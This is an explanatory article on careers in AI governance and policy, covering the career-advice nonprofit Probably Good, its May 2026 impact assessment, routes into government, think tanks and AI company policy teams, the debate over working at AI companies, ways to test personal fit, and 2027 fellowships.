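# Probably Good's guidance on careers in AI governance and policy

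## What is Probably Good, and what does it offer people considering AI governance?

AI governance is the set of laws, policies, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of making them. Civil servants, legislative staff, think-tank researchers and policy teams inside AI companies do this work. *AI safety*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good), lists governance beside technical alignment, the research on getting AI systems to follow human or moral goals. Its examples of governance are global coordination on regulating AI and incentives for companies to be more cautious. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a common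 reason for entering the field: technical research alone may not prevent a catastrophe, so government policy and corporate governance may also be needed. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* describes some of the jobs as research, some as explaining technical matters to decision-makers who lack the background, and some as close to ordinary bureaucratic work. It also reports far more open roles than qualified people where the work needs technical skill.

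Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. AI is one of many subjects it covers. Two brothers, Omer and Sella Nevo, launched it on 6 November 2020 with a post on the EA Forum. Omer had co-founded and run a startup, Neowize, and Sella headed Google's flood forecasting project. Both had helped found Effective Altruism Israel and had given career advice locally for several years. According to the launch post, 80,000 Hours mostly guided people who aimed to work on its own priority problems, and the brothers wanted to help capable people who didn't.

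### How it grew

The first version of the website went up in March 2021, mainly to collect feedback. A version with more than double the content followed that October. Even then, Probably Good told forum readers that the vast majority of people would do better to start with 80,000 Hours. By July 2022, the organisation had received $300,000 in total from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Probably Good*.

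In May 2023, Probably Good announced a redesigned site, a complete career guide and a one-on-one advising service in *Probably Good launches improved website & 1-on-1 advising* (2023). The advisers expected to take people of almost any age, level of experience and cause area at first, and to specialise later if they found a neglected group. A cause area is a problem that a career might address, such as AI risk, global health or animal welfare. Probably Good added a job board in May 2024.

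The larger change came at the end of 2024, when Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave Probably Good a grant to expand. The founders moved to a new board, and Itamar Shatz, previously head of growth, became executive director. According to Probably Good's *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next* (2026), the new management also dropped the existing advising programme and rebuilt it almost from scratch. Advising reopened in April 2025, so older descriptions of the service refer to the discontinued programme.

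### Advice that starts from the reader's values

The founders said at launch that they would help each person do as much good as possible given that person's values, circumstances and motivations. In practice, the adviser accepts the person's choice of cause area, within limits, and looks for the strongest options under the person's constraints. Someone might be tied to a region or a profession, or might want to make a difference from inside a large corporation or earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

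Three principles underlie this. The first is to have as much impact as possible rather than settle for doing some good. The second is agnosticism. When a recommendation depends on an unresolved philosophical or empirical question, Probably Good commits to saying which assumptions make a career path look promising and which don't. It is not agnostic about well-established evidence or views on which the relevant experts agree. The third principle is to treat the whole project as an experiment and drop what fails.

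AI governance is a good test of the second principle because so much about it is unresolved. The value someone sees in a job drafting AI rules will depend on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how soon they expect very capable systems, how much they think a single official can change, and how much weight they give to people not yet born. An adviser following the Nevos' rule would explain these considerations and leave the person to judge them. This suits readers who already have views better than those who have none and hope to learn whether AI matters more than malaria. The first two principles also conflict somewhat, since optimising requires ranking options and an agnostic adviser declines to rank them. The founders were aware of this, and their open questions at launch included how to define and maintain a consistent agnostic worldview.

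The career guide applies this approach through a sequence of questions, according to a summary by BetterEvaluation, a resource library for evaluators. Readers first reflect on their values, on global problems and on what making an impact means. They then judge particular roles by the significance of the problem, the leverage of the role (how far it multiplies one person's effort) and personal fit (how well they are likely to do the work compared with others who might do it). The guide also covers career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, contacts and credentials that make later work more effective. This matters in policy, where a first job may be worth taking for the skills and contacts it provides, even if the job itself changes little. In April 2024, Probably Good condensed the guide into seven articles that each take about five minutes to read.

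The founders also imagined the organisation as a "router", helping people make a preliminary decision and then passing them on to specialists. That was still the idea in May 2026, when staff were asked how the service differed from its peers and replied that it offers a broad view across causes and might then refer people to a specialist organisation. For AI governance, it is probably best thought of as a place to decide whether to pursue the field at all, with detailed advice on particular legislatures and fellowships coming from elsewhere. An early planning document from Probably Good also makes the more tactical point that people who begin with an easier career change may later consider one with a larger effect.

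The name is also part of the method, because it signals uncertainty from the start. A commenter on the launch post objected that "Probably Good" suggested a lack of ambition, and another reader later cited the comment's 75 upvotes as evidence of a problem. One of the founders replied that they worried more about people expecting too much certainty and following advice with less thought than it needs. In one-on-one calls, the founder had found it very hard to correct expectations half an hour in, and much easier in the first few minutes.

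### What it has published on policy and AI

No text of a Probably Good career profile on AI governance could be found, nor does any title among its forum posts up to May 2026 name one, so its title, date, authors and revisions remain unknown and the account here rests on its other publications. A career profile is Probably Good's term for an article that assesses one line of work. The subjects it has announced on the forum include grantmaking, people management, medicine, monitoring and evaluation, prioritisation research and communications. The closest early one to government work appeared in July 2022, when Probably Good listed a profile of civil service careers in low- and middle-income countries.

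A general treatment of policy came on 4 December 2025. Probably Good (2025), in *An introductory guide to policy careers*, described an approachable introduction for people who find such careers hard to picture from outside. The guide has four parts:

- the basic case for policy careers, with examples from several cause areas
- the kinds of role and organisation involved
- how geography and nationality affect which areas of policy are most promising
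- practical suggestions for testing personal fit and getting in

The announcement doesn't mention AI, so someone who wants to work in AI governance should expect guidance on policy work in general, much of which still applies. The part on nationality may matter more than a newcomer would guess, because nationality can rule people out of a role regardless of skill. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* points out that most US federal roles require citizenship, which a Canadian or Indian graduate planning a career around Washington needs to know early. Readers will need more specialised sources to learn how AI models work or which bodies regulate them.

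Probably Good published an article on AI itself in May 2026. Introducing it in *Probably Good's Quick takes*, Probably Good (2026) claimed that systems matching or exceeding human intelligence "could very plausibly arrive within the next decade". The article draws on work by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, and focuses on problems other than the familiar safety ones. It covers the risk that a burst of technological progress leaves society unprepared for dangerous inventions such as engineered pathogens, and the effect of growing reliance on AI for information on how people and institutions form beliefs. It also covers the danger that institutions or groups could use AI to entrench their power and values, and the question of whether AI systems might be sentient and what people would then owe them. The article ends with ways to work on these problems and organisations that already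 do.

Most of these are questions for governance at least as much as for engineering. To explain the first, the article compares technological development to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are beneficial, a few are very dangerous, and nobody can tell which until they are drawn. Advanced AI would tip the urn over and spill thousands at once, faster than anyone could evaluate them. The comparison makes clear why somebody might want to work on how quickly institutions can respond, but it assumes that evaluation stays slow while invention speeds up. If the same AI systems also helped regulators test new technologies, the gap would be smaller, and a person entering this work would want to know by how much.

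Probably Good's job board is its more practical offering for people who have moved past reading about careers. It is aimed at people who want to do good and may never have heard of effective altruism. The board listed more than 1,200 roles in January 2026 and more than 1,600 by the end of May, and users can filter them by cause area, location and type of role. In April, *Launching a massively improved version of our job board* (Probably Good, 2026) announced an overhaul that brought a better interface and email alerts, so people looking for AI policy work can have new vacancies sent to them. Staff mark jobs as "highlighted" when they feel more confident about their impact, so an ordinary listing is a weaker endorsement, and neither is a judgement about the applicant. The board deliberately includes many jobs that are not highlighted, because Probably Good thinks a less certain role may still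 be the right choice for a particular person, given their fit and the competition.

### The impact assessment of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the organisation published highlights from an internal assessment of roughly the previous year and a half. It had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers and more than 190 change their career plans. Over 380 people had taken about 1,100 smaller steps, such as volunteering, donating, attending events or learning a skill. Two newly hired advisers had held more than 500 calls. Staff had also run 18 workshops for over 380 participants and shared more than 240 referrals for 11 vacancies, then paused both programmes to focus on advising.

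The title of the post claims growth of about ten times. Probably Good gives growth multiples for four measures, and dividing each figure by its multiple shows roughly where it started:

| Measure | Latest figure | Stated growth | Implied earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People moved into impactful careers | 85+ | 17x | about 5 |
| Job-board clicks per year | 150,000+ | 38x | about 4,000 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 13,000+ | 29x | about 450 |
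| LinkedIn followers | 9,000+ | 20x | about 450 |

None of the four growth multiples is ten. If the earlier evaluation period lasted one year, 17x over a year and a half comes to a little over 11x a year, which might be where the title comes from, but that is a guess. The first row is the most important, and it starts from only five career changes. Had there been seven, the same 85 would have meant growth of 12x. The multiple mostly reflects how small the organisation used to be, so the 85 is more informative about what it does now.

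Even the figure of 85 matters only to the extent that those people would otherwise have done something less useful. A commenter, Siobhan Ball, asked how the organisation separates its own effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Staff replied that they ask people how likely they were to make the change without the service, read the notes people provide, and look at which services each person used. They called this "very much a work in progress".

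These are reasonable questions, but the answers depend heavily on people's guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who has just landed a good job after a friendly call may well give the call too much credit. Probably Good also asks job-board users to write in if they land a role, telling them that even a short message makes a huge difference to its ability to keep the services running. That encourages successful and grateful people to respond, while those who applied for forty posts and got none have little reason to write. It can also lead to undercounting, since many people who find a job will never mention it. A comparison group, such as applicants the advisers turned away, would help, but the published highlights don't include one.

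An organisation can also count career changes that later fall through. High Impact Professionals (HIP), a similar organisation, reported removing a small number of transitions from its totals because they had never happened. Probably Good's figures may later need a similar correction.

Employers can supply better evidence. In the comments on the assessment, Aidan Alexander of FarmKind, which raises money for farmed-animal charities, wrote that FarmKind's first hire had found the organisation through Probably Good. This is only one case, and it comes from outside AI governance. The job board's links now carry a tag that lets employers see which applications came through the board, so more reports could follow if employers choose to share them.

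The post doesn't break down the 85 by cause area or programme, so readers can't tell how many, if any, went into AI policy. That number would be the most useful one for someone considering AI governance.

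## What are the main routes into AI governance, and what does each require?

The three main kinds of employer in AI governance are governments, AI companies and think tanks. Governments can make binding rules, and AI companies decide what to build and when to release it. Think tanks have no authority over either, but their staff have more time to work out what a good rule would look like. 80,000 Hours publishes the most detailed public advice on these jobs, but it concentrates on Washington, so it's less useful to someone in Delhi or Brussels.

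### Government

Daily work in the US Congress depends heavily on the office. Staff in a member's personal office deal with constituents, scheduling and communications, and cover a wide range of issues that may include AI. Committee staff specialise in the subjects their committee controls and do more of the drafting. Interns can't specialise in AI risk and will probably spend much of their time answering phones, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to the main US institutions. Weeks of more than 60 hours are common when Congress is in session.

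Agency jobs are more varied. At the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, officials decide which chips companies may export and to whom. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop ways to test what AI models can do. Other federal employees run laboratory experiments or manage defence contracts. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, an older set of notes from a series of talks by policy professionals, reports that meetings and emails fill much of the day in policy work generally.

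Even junior staff can affect decisions, because legislators and senior officials don't have time to master every subject and rely on people they trust. US chip controls show what a well-informed official could contribute. In October 2022, the government restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold. Within months, as 80,000 Hours recounts, Nvidia had a new chip on sale to Chinese customers with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Someone who understood chip design and was present when officials chose that threshold might have foreseen this.

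80,000 Hours draws the general lesson that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. Implementation here means getting details right, handling the politics between agencies and drafting language that holds up. The chip case supports this, because agreement on the goal was never the problem. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 to close another loophole, which had let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud.

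The organisation's other example is less convincing. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mostly addressed prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl drove the increase. Better implementation wouldn't have corrected that focus.

The claim is most plausible if "ideas" means broad proposals. Busy officials rarely turn a vague proposal into policy, and each has only certain powers. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers* therefore recommends very specific proposals that a particular person in government has the authority to adopt. People outside government can write those too, so the bottleneck is a weaker argument for a government job than it first appears.

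Congress is the easiest federal institution to enter young. Most roles require few formal credentials, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years, though entry-level pay is notoriously low. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. Agencies also have strict formatting rules for applications and take months to hire, although a fellowship can bypass many of these hurdles. Few people start in the White House. *The US AI policy landscape* notes that 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff under President Biden had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in President Trump's first term.

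State governments are easier to get into and often give new staff more responsibility. California and New York have both passed transparency laws for developers of the most capable AI models, so the work can matter. The main risk is that Congress can override state law.

All of these jobs require a working knowledge of AI, an understanding of how bills and rules are made, and an ability to build relationships. Someone trying to enter a new part of Washington may need 20 to 30 informal conversations. Policy master's degrees and law degrees help, but 80,000 Hours' guidance on doctorates is inconsistent. Its review of US government work lists PhDs in relevant fields among the useful degrees, while *The US AI policy landscape* describes them as generally a poor use of time for policy careers, since they can take more than six years and are rarely worthwhile outside academia and some technical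 niches. The second view looks safer for most people, especially those who expect the important decisions on AI within three to five years. The guide suggests that this group consider congressional jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree.

Some restrictions are unrelated to ability. Most federal posts require citizenship, and green card holders can take some congressional roles but are less likely to be hired. Many jobs also require people to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. A security clearance can take more than a year, and past drug use or foreign ties can make it harder to get. Jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, and for many roles even a past donation can tie someone to one party. Civil servants stay when the presidency changes hands, but the roughly 4,000 political appointees in the executive branch usually leave. Congressional staffers can lose their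 jobs if their boss loses an election.

Government work also gives people more scope to do damage. A bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report is to correct. 80,000 Hours warns that staff could associate AI safety with one political camp, give the false impression that the risks are under control, or suppress a very beneficial technology. Staff may never learn which effect they had.

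A government job also doesn't always come with government power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but note that it has no legal power to make companies share those models and depends on the companies' goodwill.

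### Think tanks and research institutes

Think-tank staff do research and work with officials, and a person may be good at only one of these. A researcher might spend months studying whether inspectors could verify how much computing power a company uses, reading technical papers, talking to engineers and writing up the answer. Someone working with officials has to find the office that could act on the answer, learn what its staff care about and contact them at the right time.

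The balance between the two can surprise people who come from universities. One speaker in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* said that their think tank used reports mostly as excuses to get meetings with policymakers, who rarely have time for anything longer than a clear summary. Most of the persuading then happens in the briefing. It also helps to know who controls what. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, for example, advises the president but controls little funding, so calling it to ask for pandemic preparedness money would probably be a waste of time.

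Think tanks also influence government by supplying its staff. New administrations recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and junior researchers sometimes get their first political job because a senior colleague is appointed.

The main drawback of think tank work is that it is removed from the actual policy decisions. *The US AI policy landscape* describes its effect as "lumpy": occasionally very large, but hard to predict. It quotes Andrew Selee, formerly of the Woodrow Wilson Center, who said that if the test is getting policy implemented, most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time". *Takeaways on US Policy Careers* is much more optimistic about policy work as a whole. It cites one official who counted about six moments that would each have justified a career in government, and another speaker who had plausibly secured billions of dollars for an important cause within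 months.

The notes acknowledge a selection effect, since people with unusual successes were more likely to give talks and be remembered. Selee's expectation is a better guide for newcomers. The skills and contacts they gain in a first think-tank job will probably matter more than any report they write there.

People usually enter AI governance through junior research posts and fellowships. For example, summer fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, will spend three months in Washington in 2027, each working on a research project of their choice with expert guidance. Employers don't all want the same background. RAND is a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Wildeford reported in *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* that when RAND was expanding its technology policy centre, it wanted machine-learning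 engineers and semiconductor experts as well as policy specialists and "excellent generalists".

Clear writing and analysis matter in nearly all think tank jobs. Many are open to people without US citizenship, so think tanks are the obvious starting point for foreigners who want to work on American policy. For those who can choose, Congress may be the stronger credential, because three years there often signals more practical political knowledge than three years at a think tank.

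### Where technical skills are scarce

All three kinds of employer hire for technical governance jobs, which require technical knowledge of AI. The work includes designing rules on computing hardware, judging whether a test of a model shows what its developer claims, and setting security standards to stop thieves from copying a model. Independent auditors also do some of this work. The nonprofit METR, for example, evaluates whether models have dangerous capabilities.

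The required level of technical knowledge is lower than many engineers assume. 80,000 Hours reports that people with a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington. They should understand how developers build modern AI systems and be able to follow research papers, but they don't need to be able to train a leading model. For many roles, being able to explain a technical point to a senator's staffer matters more than working at the research frontier. Technical governance research is more demanding and requires many of the same skills as AI safety research. One substantial, widely read analysis of a narrow question, such as how to define a high-performance chip, can quickly establish someone's credibility.

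It is less clear how much political skill these people need. *Techies Wanted*, a post encouraging people with science and engineering backgrounds to enter the field, says that most such roles require neither an extensive political background nor unusually good social skills. But 80,000 Hours considers relationship-building as important as expertise in US government work. These views probably differ because the skill required depends on a person's colleagues. An engineer who tests models alongside other engineers needs less political skill than one who is the only technical person in a Senate office, so applicants would benefit from asking who is on the team.

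Pay is well below what the same skills earn in industry, and the gap widens with seniority. Some jobs are also less technical than they sound and involve more writing and talking than building. 80,000 Hours bases its claim of a shortage of qualified people on its own knowledge of the field and gives no count of vacancies or applicants. Even with such a shortage, competition can be fierce for the few jobs open to beginners.

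### Policy teams at AI companies

Policy staff at AI companies help write their employer's rules for testing and releasing models, carry out governance research, and deal with governments. In an ordinary week, one of them might draft a test that a model must pass before release, spend several meetings persuading engineers and product managers to accept it, and then prepare the company's comments on a bill.

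The main attraction is access, since people who design safety policies inside a company can work directly with the systems and staff those policies will cover (80,000 Hours, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 2023, substantially updated August 2024). One company's rules may also spread to others. Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for rolling out more powerful models safely, in the summer of 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created comparable frameworks over the following year. 80,000 Hours says the first "seems to have influenced" the others, and the order of events alone doesn't support a much stronger claim.

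Few of these company roles are entry-level. They can require years of experience and a thorough understanding of both the technology and its risks, which makes them hard to fill. Someone who hopes to change a company's decisions from inside also needs the social skills to persuade colleagues and enough savings to be able to resign.

Policy jobs at AI companies pay well, but they carry a clear conflict of interest, because policy staff help shape the laws that will bind their employer and its competitors. Compensation often includes shares and rewards people for staying, so some remain longer than they think they should. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Governments, auditors and other employers that value independence may later worry about applicants who have worked at an AI company, particularly if they still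 own shares in it. Staff may also gradually adopt their colleagues' views just because they see them every day.

### The dispute over working for AI companies

The more basic objection is that the work may make a catastrophe more likely. The leading companies are trying to build very powerful general AI, and competition pushes them to hurry. Almost any job that helps such a company succeed also helps it build this technology sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours finds this argument "very powerful". It advises people to avoid most jobs at these companies, including sales, communications and human resources, unless they are very confident that the company is a force for good.

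It makes an exception for jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, including safety research, information security and some governance work, on the grounds that these jobs speed up progress less and may reduce risk more. It also allows that speed could sometimes help, for instance if an unusually responsible company stayed ahead of careless ones. That depends on such a company existing, and applicants will hear the most flattering account of a company from its own staff. Policy jobs are hard to classify this way because one policy manager may work to strengthen a safety bill while another works to weaken it.

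80,000 Hours disputes the common defence that somebody else would take the job anyway. It argues that an offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and quick hiring suggest a shortage of talent. Doing the work better makes things worse if the work is harmful.

An anonymous adviser quoted in the review argued that even jobs that directly advance AI do little harm, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field. The adviser thought that what this person could learn and later use for safety would probably be worth much more. But the 1/6,000 estimate assumes that all the authors matter equally to the most advanced systems, and someone a leading company has picked out and pays very well probably contributes far more than the average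 author. 80,000 Hours is also wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical acts, but doesn't rule it out completely.

Critics on the EA Forum complained that the organisation's job board was less cautious. It listed jobs such as IT support and prompt engineering at AI companies, described its listings as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, and gave applicants no warning about the employers. One critic also doubted that policy staff at these companies would push for real limits, since companies usually lobby to open markets and avoid restrictions.

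Staff removed one software engineering vacancy and kept most of the rest. They replied that they didn't think safety research at these companies was harmful on balance, that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some people, and that they listed only roles consistent with the published review. This defends the listings but doesn't answer the complaint about warnings, because someone who clicks straight through to an application may never see the review. The reply also predates the current version of the review, which is more cautious. When 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) announced that version, they wrote that events over the previous year had made them more concerned about work at these companies, but they still concluded that some people should take these jobs.

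Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, came to favour working in government. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he wrote that technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than the rest of AI safety. He had also been uncomfortable that safety work at a company speeds up AI as well as making it safer. In *Reflections on AISI* (May 2026), he wrote that he had once believed most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a company, and called this "a bad take". Some research still goes most smoothly at a company, such as experiments that need full access to the internals of the newest models. Irving also urged experienced researchers to apply for senior posts at AISI, where he had seen technical work feed into policy. In his first few days there, officials asked him to check the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of AI safety pledges.

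Irving went further in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for government or independent nonprofits. The companies already employ many of them, so one more adds less there than elsewhere. He accepted that a mass departure would probably be bad. By then he had co-founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit that could benefit if people took this advice, but he had made much the same case two years earlier as a government employee.

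The argument is strongest for experienced technical researchers. A policy specialist who leaves a company gives up direct influence over its decisions, and a body such as AISI can't make up for that loss because it can't compel the company to cooperate. Recent graduates can't get a research director's post.

### How people change routes

People move between these employers. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, Jade Leung led governance at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced Leung's appointment as the institute's vice-chair. Daniel Kokotajlo left policy research at OpenAI and founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, had worked at AISI and then at GovAI.

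One choice affects the next, as in the case of Dana, a hypothetical American graduate with a computer science degree and no ties to either political party. A Washington think tank hires Dana as a research assistant on computing hardware. Over two years Dana learns the export rules, drafts memos, sits in on briefings and publishes an analysis of how a chip designer could evade a performance threshold. A Senate committee staffer reads it and asks for a meeting.

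Dana first moves to that committee's staff. This requires choosing a party, which will rule out some options later, and working much longer hours. In return, Dana gets a chance to write the definition of a restricted chip into a bill. Since stand-alone bills rarely pass, Dana's colleagues try to attach it to the annual defence bill. Then the party loses its majority, and therefore its control of the committee's agenda.

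Dana now has offers from a research nonprofit and an AI company. The nonprofit job is for a team manager, similar to *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*, a vacancy in Berkeley that combines running a research group with producing proposals for US and international bodies. The company pays far more and would let Dana help set the tests its models must pass before release. Dana takes the company job, saves part of the salary in case quitting becomes necessary, and plans to sell the company shares before applying to any regulator. A Canadian classmate with the same degree could have taken the think-tank job and perhaps the company one, but probably couldn't have worked in the Senate without a green card.

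## How can someone test whether the work suits them?

Career advisers use "personal fit" in two senses. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines it as a person's chance of succeeding in a job compared with the average. A November 2025 Probably Good article on landing jobs uses it to mean the match between a role and an applicant's experience, qualifications and preferences, which is closer to what an employer can see beforehand. The two can differ, since an engineer who looks like a poor match on paper may write excellent chip rules, and an applicant with three policy internships may turn out to hate drafting.

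According to 80,000 Hours, performance matters for doing good because people differ greatly in how well they do the same job, and by more than most of them expect. Suppose the person who would otherwise get a committee post would do 10 units of good a year in it. Someone who would do 13 adds 3 by taking the job, but someone who would do 9 makes things slightly worse, despite spending the year on an important problem.

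Probably Good's article looks at fit from the employer's side. A hiring manager needs someone to fill a specific gap, and being generally excellent isn't enough. For an entry-level operations job at a startup, a recent graduate with a three-month operations internship is a stronger candidate than a director with 20 years at large corporations. The manager would wonder whether the director wants to do basic daily tasks, will stay, or will accept the salary. A senior machine-learning researcher who applies for a junior post in a Senate office would raise the same doubts.

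Applicants need to show quickly that they can do the work, would suit the team and want this job in particular. Probably Good's rule of thumb is that they have five seconds to get a manager's attention, 30 seconds to become a serious candidate and about two minutes to reach the next round. It advises people who are changing fields to explain why, and to play down irrelevant credentials, even a PhD. It also advises applicants not to apply if they can't meet a hard requirement, such as the right to work in a country.

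Most of this advice is about demonstrating fit to others, but the advice to treat applications as data also helps people discover whether they fit. After, say, 30 applications or 50 hours of work, applicants should look at where they fail. Someone who keeps failing work tests should work on that kind of task, while someone who never reaches that stage may need better materials, different roles or more skills. Work tests are better evidence of fit than the first round because they are short samples of the job, whereas an early rejection may only reflect a bad cover letter.

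### Cheap tests first

Probably Good's announcement of its policy guide doesn't list the guide's tests of fit, but 80,000 Hours suggests a sequence that takes roughly this long: two to five hours of reading, two to 20 hours of conversations, a project of one to four weeks, then an internship or graduate study lasting two months to two years. It advises people to write down beforehand what information would most change their ranking of careers, and to stop when their answers stop changing or they run out of time. In a guide last updated in January 2024, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps place technology specialists in government, similarly groups its tests by length, from hours to years.

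Someone can test their interest in AI policy by reading real documents, such as a bill, an agency rule and a think-tank paper on the same subject. This shows whether their interest extends to definitions and exemptions or only to the big questions, though not whether they could write such documents themselves. One dull paper means little, but a person who has tried five on different subjects and wanted to stop each time should doubt that a research job would suit them. Someone who starts rewriting a badly drafted clause has good reason to keep pursuing the work.

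Conversations with people who do the work show how they spend their weeks. They are less reliable about whether the job is enjoyable, because most people who hated it have left, so at least one conversation should be with someone who quit. If several people independently describe the core of the job as something the newcomer dislikes, such as asking strangers for meetings, that should outweigh any enthusiasm for the subject.

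Writing a short brief is the first test that produces something other people can judge. The brief should address a named person who has the power to act on it. In *Writing about my job*, a policy analyst warns that a degree doesn't guarantee clear writing, but says humanities graduates tend to do better at it and people can improve with effort. An engineer's clumsy first draft is therefore weak evidence against a policy career, but the evidence is much stronger if a third draft has the same faults after good criticism.

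Courses take more time and test something narrower. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is a free, 40-hour online course taken in small groups over six days or six weeks. It shows whether someone can keep up with the reading and enjoys arguing about it with others, but not how they would cope with a deadline, a difficult boss or a political opponent. Someone who enjoys only the technical sessions might look at technical governance, and someone who finishes with no wish to read further has avoided a much longer commitment.

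*Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, a post by a BlueDot group facilitator, argues that funders spend heavily on courses and fellowships while people have few realistic ways to test their fit before applying to them. Writing a brief partly fills that gap because it doesn't require admission to a programme. The hard part is finding practitioners willing to criticise the brief.

### A four-week trial

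Ines, a hypothetical software engineer, works on fraud detection and can spare ten hours a week. She chooses a current bill that would make cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power. Before she begins, she writes down two results that would suggest policy work doesn't suit her: she puts off the drafting every week, or her second draft repeats the faults of the first.

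In the first week she reads the bill, the law it would amend and two think-tank papers. She also talks to a former committee staffer, who tells her which committee is handling the bill and which committee lawyer could change its wording, and she decides to write for that lawyer.

Ines writes the two pages in the second week. She knows from her fraud work how customers get around limits, and she sees that a company could open five accounts and keep each below the threshold. In her brief, she proposes that cloud providers count all accounts with the same owner or payment method together, and she includes a replacement sentence for the bill. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes policy as two predictions, one about what the future is likely to be and one about how an intervention would change that likelihood. Ines makes both explicit by estimating how many large customers would split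 their accounts under the current text and how many still could under hers.

In the third week she sends the brief to the former staffer and to a think-tank researcher. She asks where they lost interest, whether they would forward it to a colleague, and how it compares with first drafts by junior staff they have worked with, because asking whether it is good would invite a polite answer. Both say the recommendation comes too late, halfway down the second page. The researcher wants more evidence that account-splitting happens, while the staffer thinks there is already too much. The staffer also points out that part of her proposal falls under a different committee.

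Both readers noticed the buried recommendation, so it is almost certainly a real fault, but she can fix it in an hour. Their disagreement about evidence probably reflects their different workplaces and gives her a hint about which would suit her. The mistake about committees is ordinary ignorance in a newcomer.

Ines rewrites the brief in the fourth week and sends it back. If the new version puts the recommendation first and the staffer offers to pass it on, she has good reason to apply for a course or fellowship. If the recommendation is still hard to find and she dreaded the rewriting, she should expect to do less well than she had thought in a job that consists largely of briefs. If she neglected the prose because she was happily building a simulation of how customers split accounts, that would suggest she is suited to technical governance.

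The trial has to be Ines's own work. If an AI model drafts the brief, the two readers will mostly be judging the model, and she will learn little beyond whether she can choose a problem. Even if she writes it herself, four weeks of evenings at a desk will test only a small part of the job. The trial can't show her whether she would thrive in Washington's political culture, or whether she could accept not knowing if a policy she helped enact did any good. 80,000 Hours asks people considering US government work to think about both questions.

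### Internships and fellowships

An internship lets people see how colleagues treat each other, how often priorities change and how much of the day goes on tasks nobody mentioned at the interview. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, which draws on the views of about 20 policy professionals, recommends using college to explore through classes, internships and other activities, and treating direct impact as a secondary goal. Probably Good published a list of internships and a guide to getting one in April 2025. An intern may see little of the work that more senior people do, so being bored by an intern's tasks is a weaker sign of poor fit than being bored by the senior jobs. Someone who wouldn't want those jobs either has good reason to reconsider the route.

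Fellowships usually involve more responsible work, and 80,000 Hours' *US policy fellowships* calls them a great way to test fit. How much fellows learn about their fit depends on the programme's design. In GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then choose a research topic with a supervisor's help. This tests whether they can pick a good question and answer it in three months, but it is a weaker test of working on a question chosen by somebody else, which is what most policy staff do. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is closer to that experience because organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute propose projects, and the work isn't traditional research.

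Other programmes suit people with particular backgrounds. *IAPS AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* (Chishti, 2026) describes a professional programme at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). *LawAI Summer Fellowship 2027 in the United States* (Isaac O, 2026) covers one at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) whose intended applicants include law students. For someone who already works in policy, the smallest commitment may be the programme described in *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship 2027 in Washington, DC* (Molla, 2026), since it is part-time and lasts only eight weeks.

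| Fellowship | Length and dates | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Washington, winter | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | $21,000 |
| GovAI, London, winter, Applied Track | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | £12,000 |
| IAPS | Three months, spring 2027 | $18,000–$24,000 |
| LawAI, United States | Summer 2027 | $2,000 a week |

GovAI's winter program in Washington pays a stipend of $1,750 a week. Participants need the right to work in the US, and GovAI doesn't sponsor visas for the program. GovAI may arrange part-time places for people who already work on related subjects in the city.

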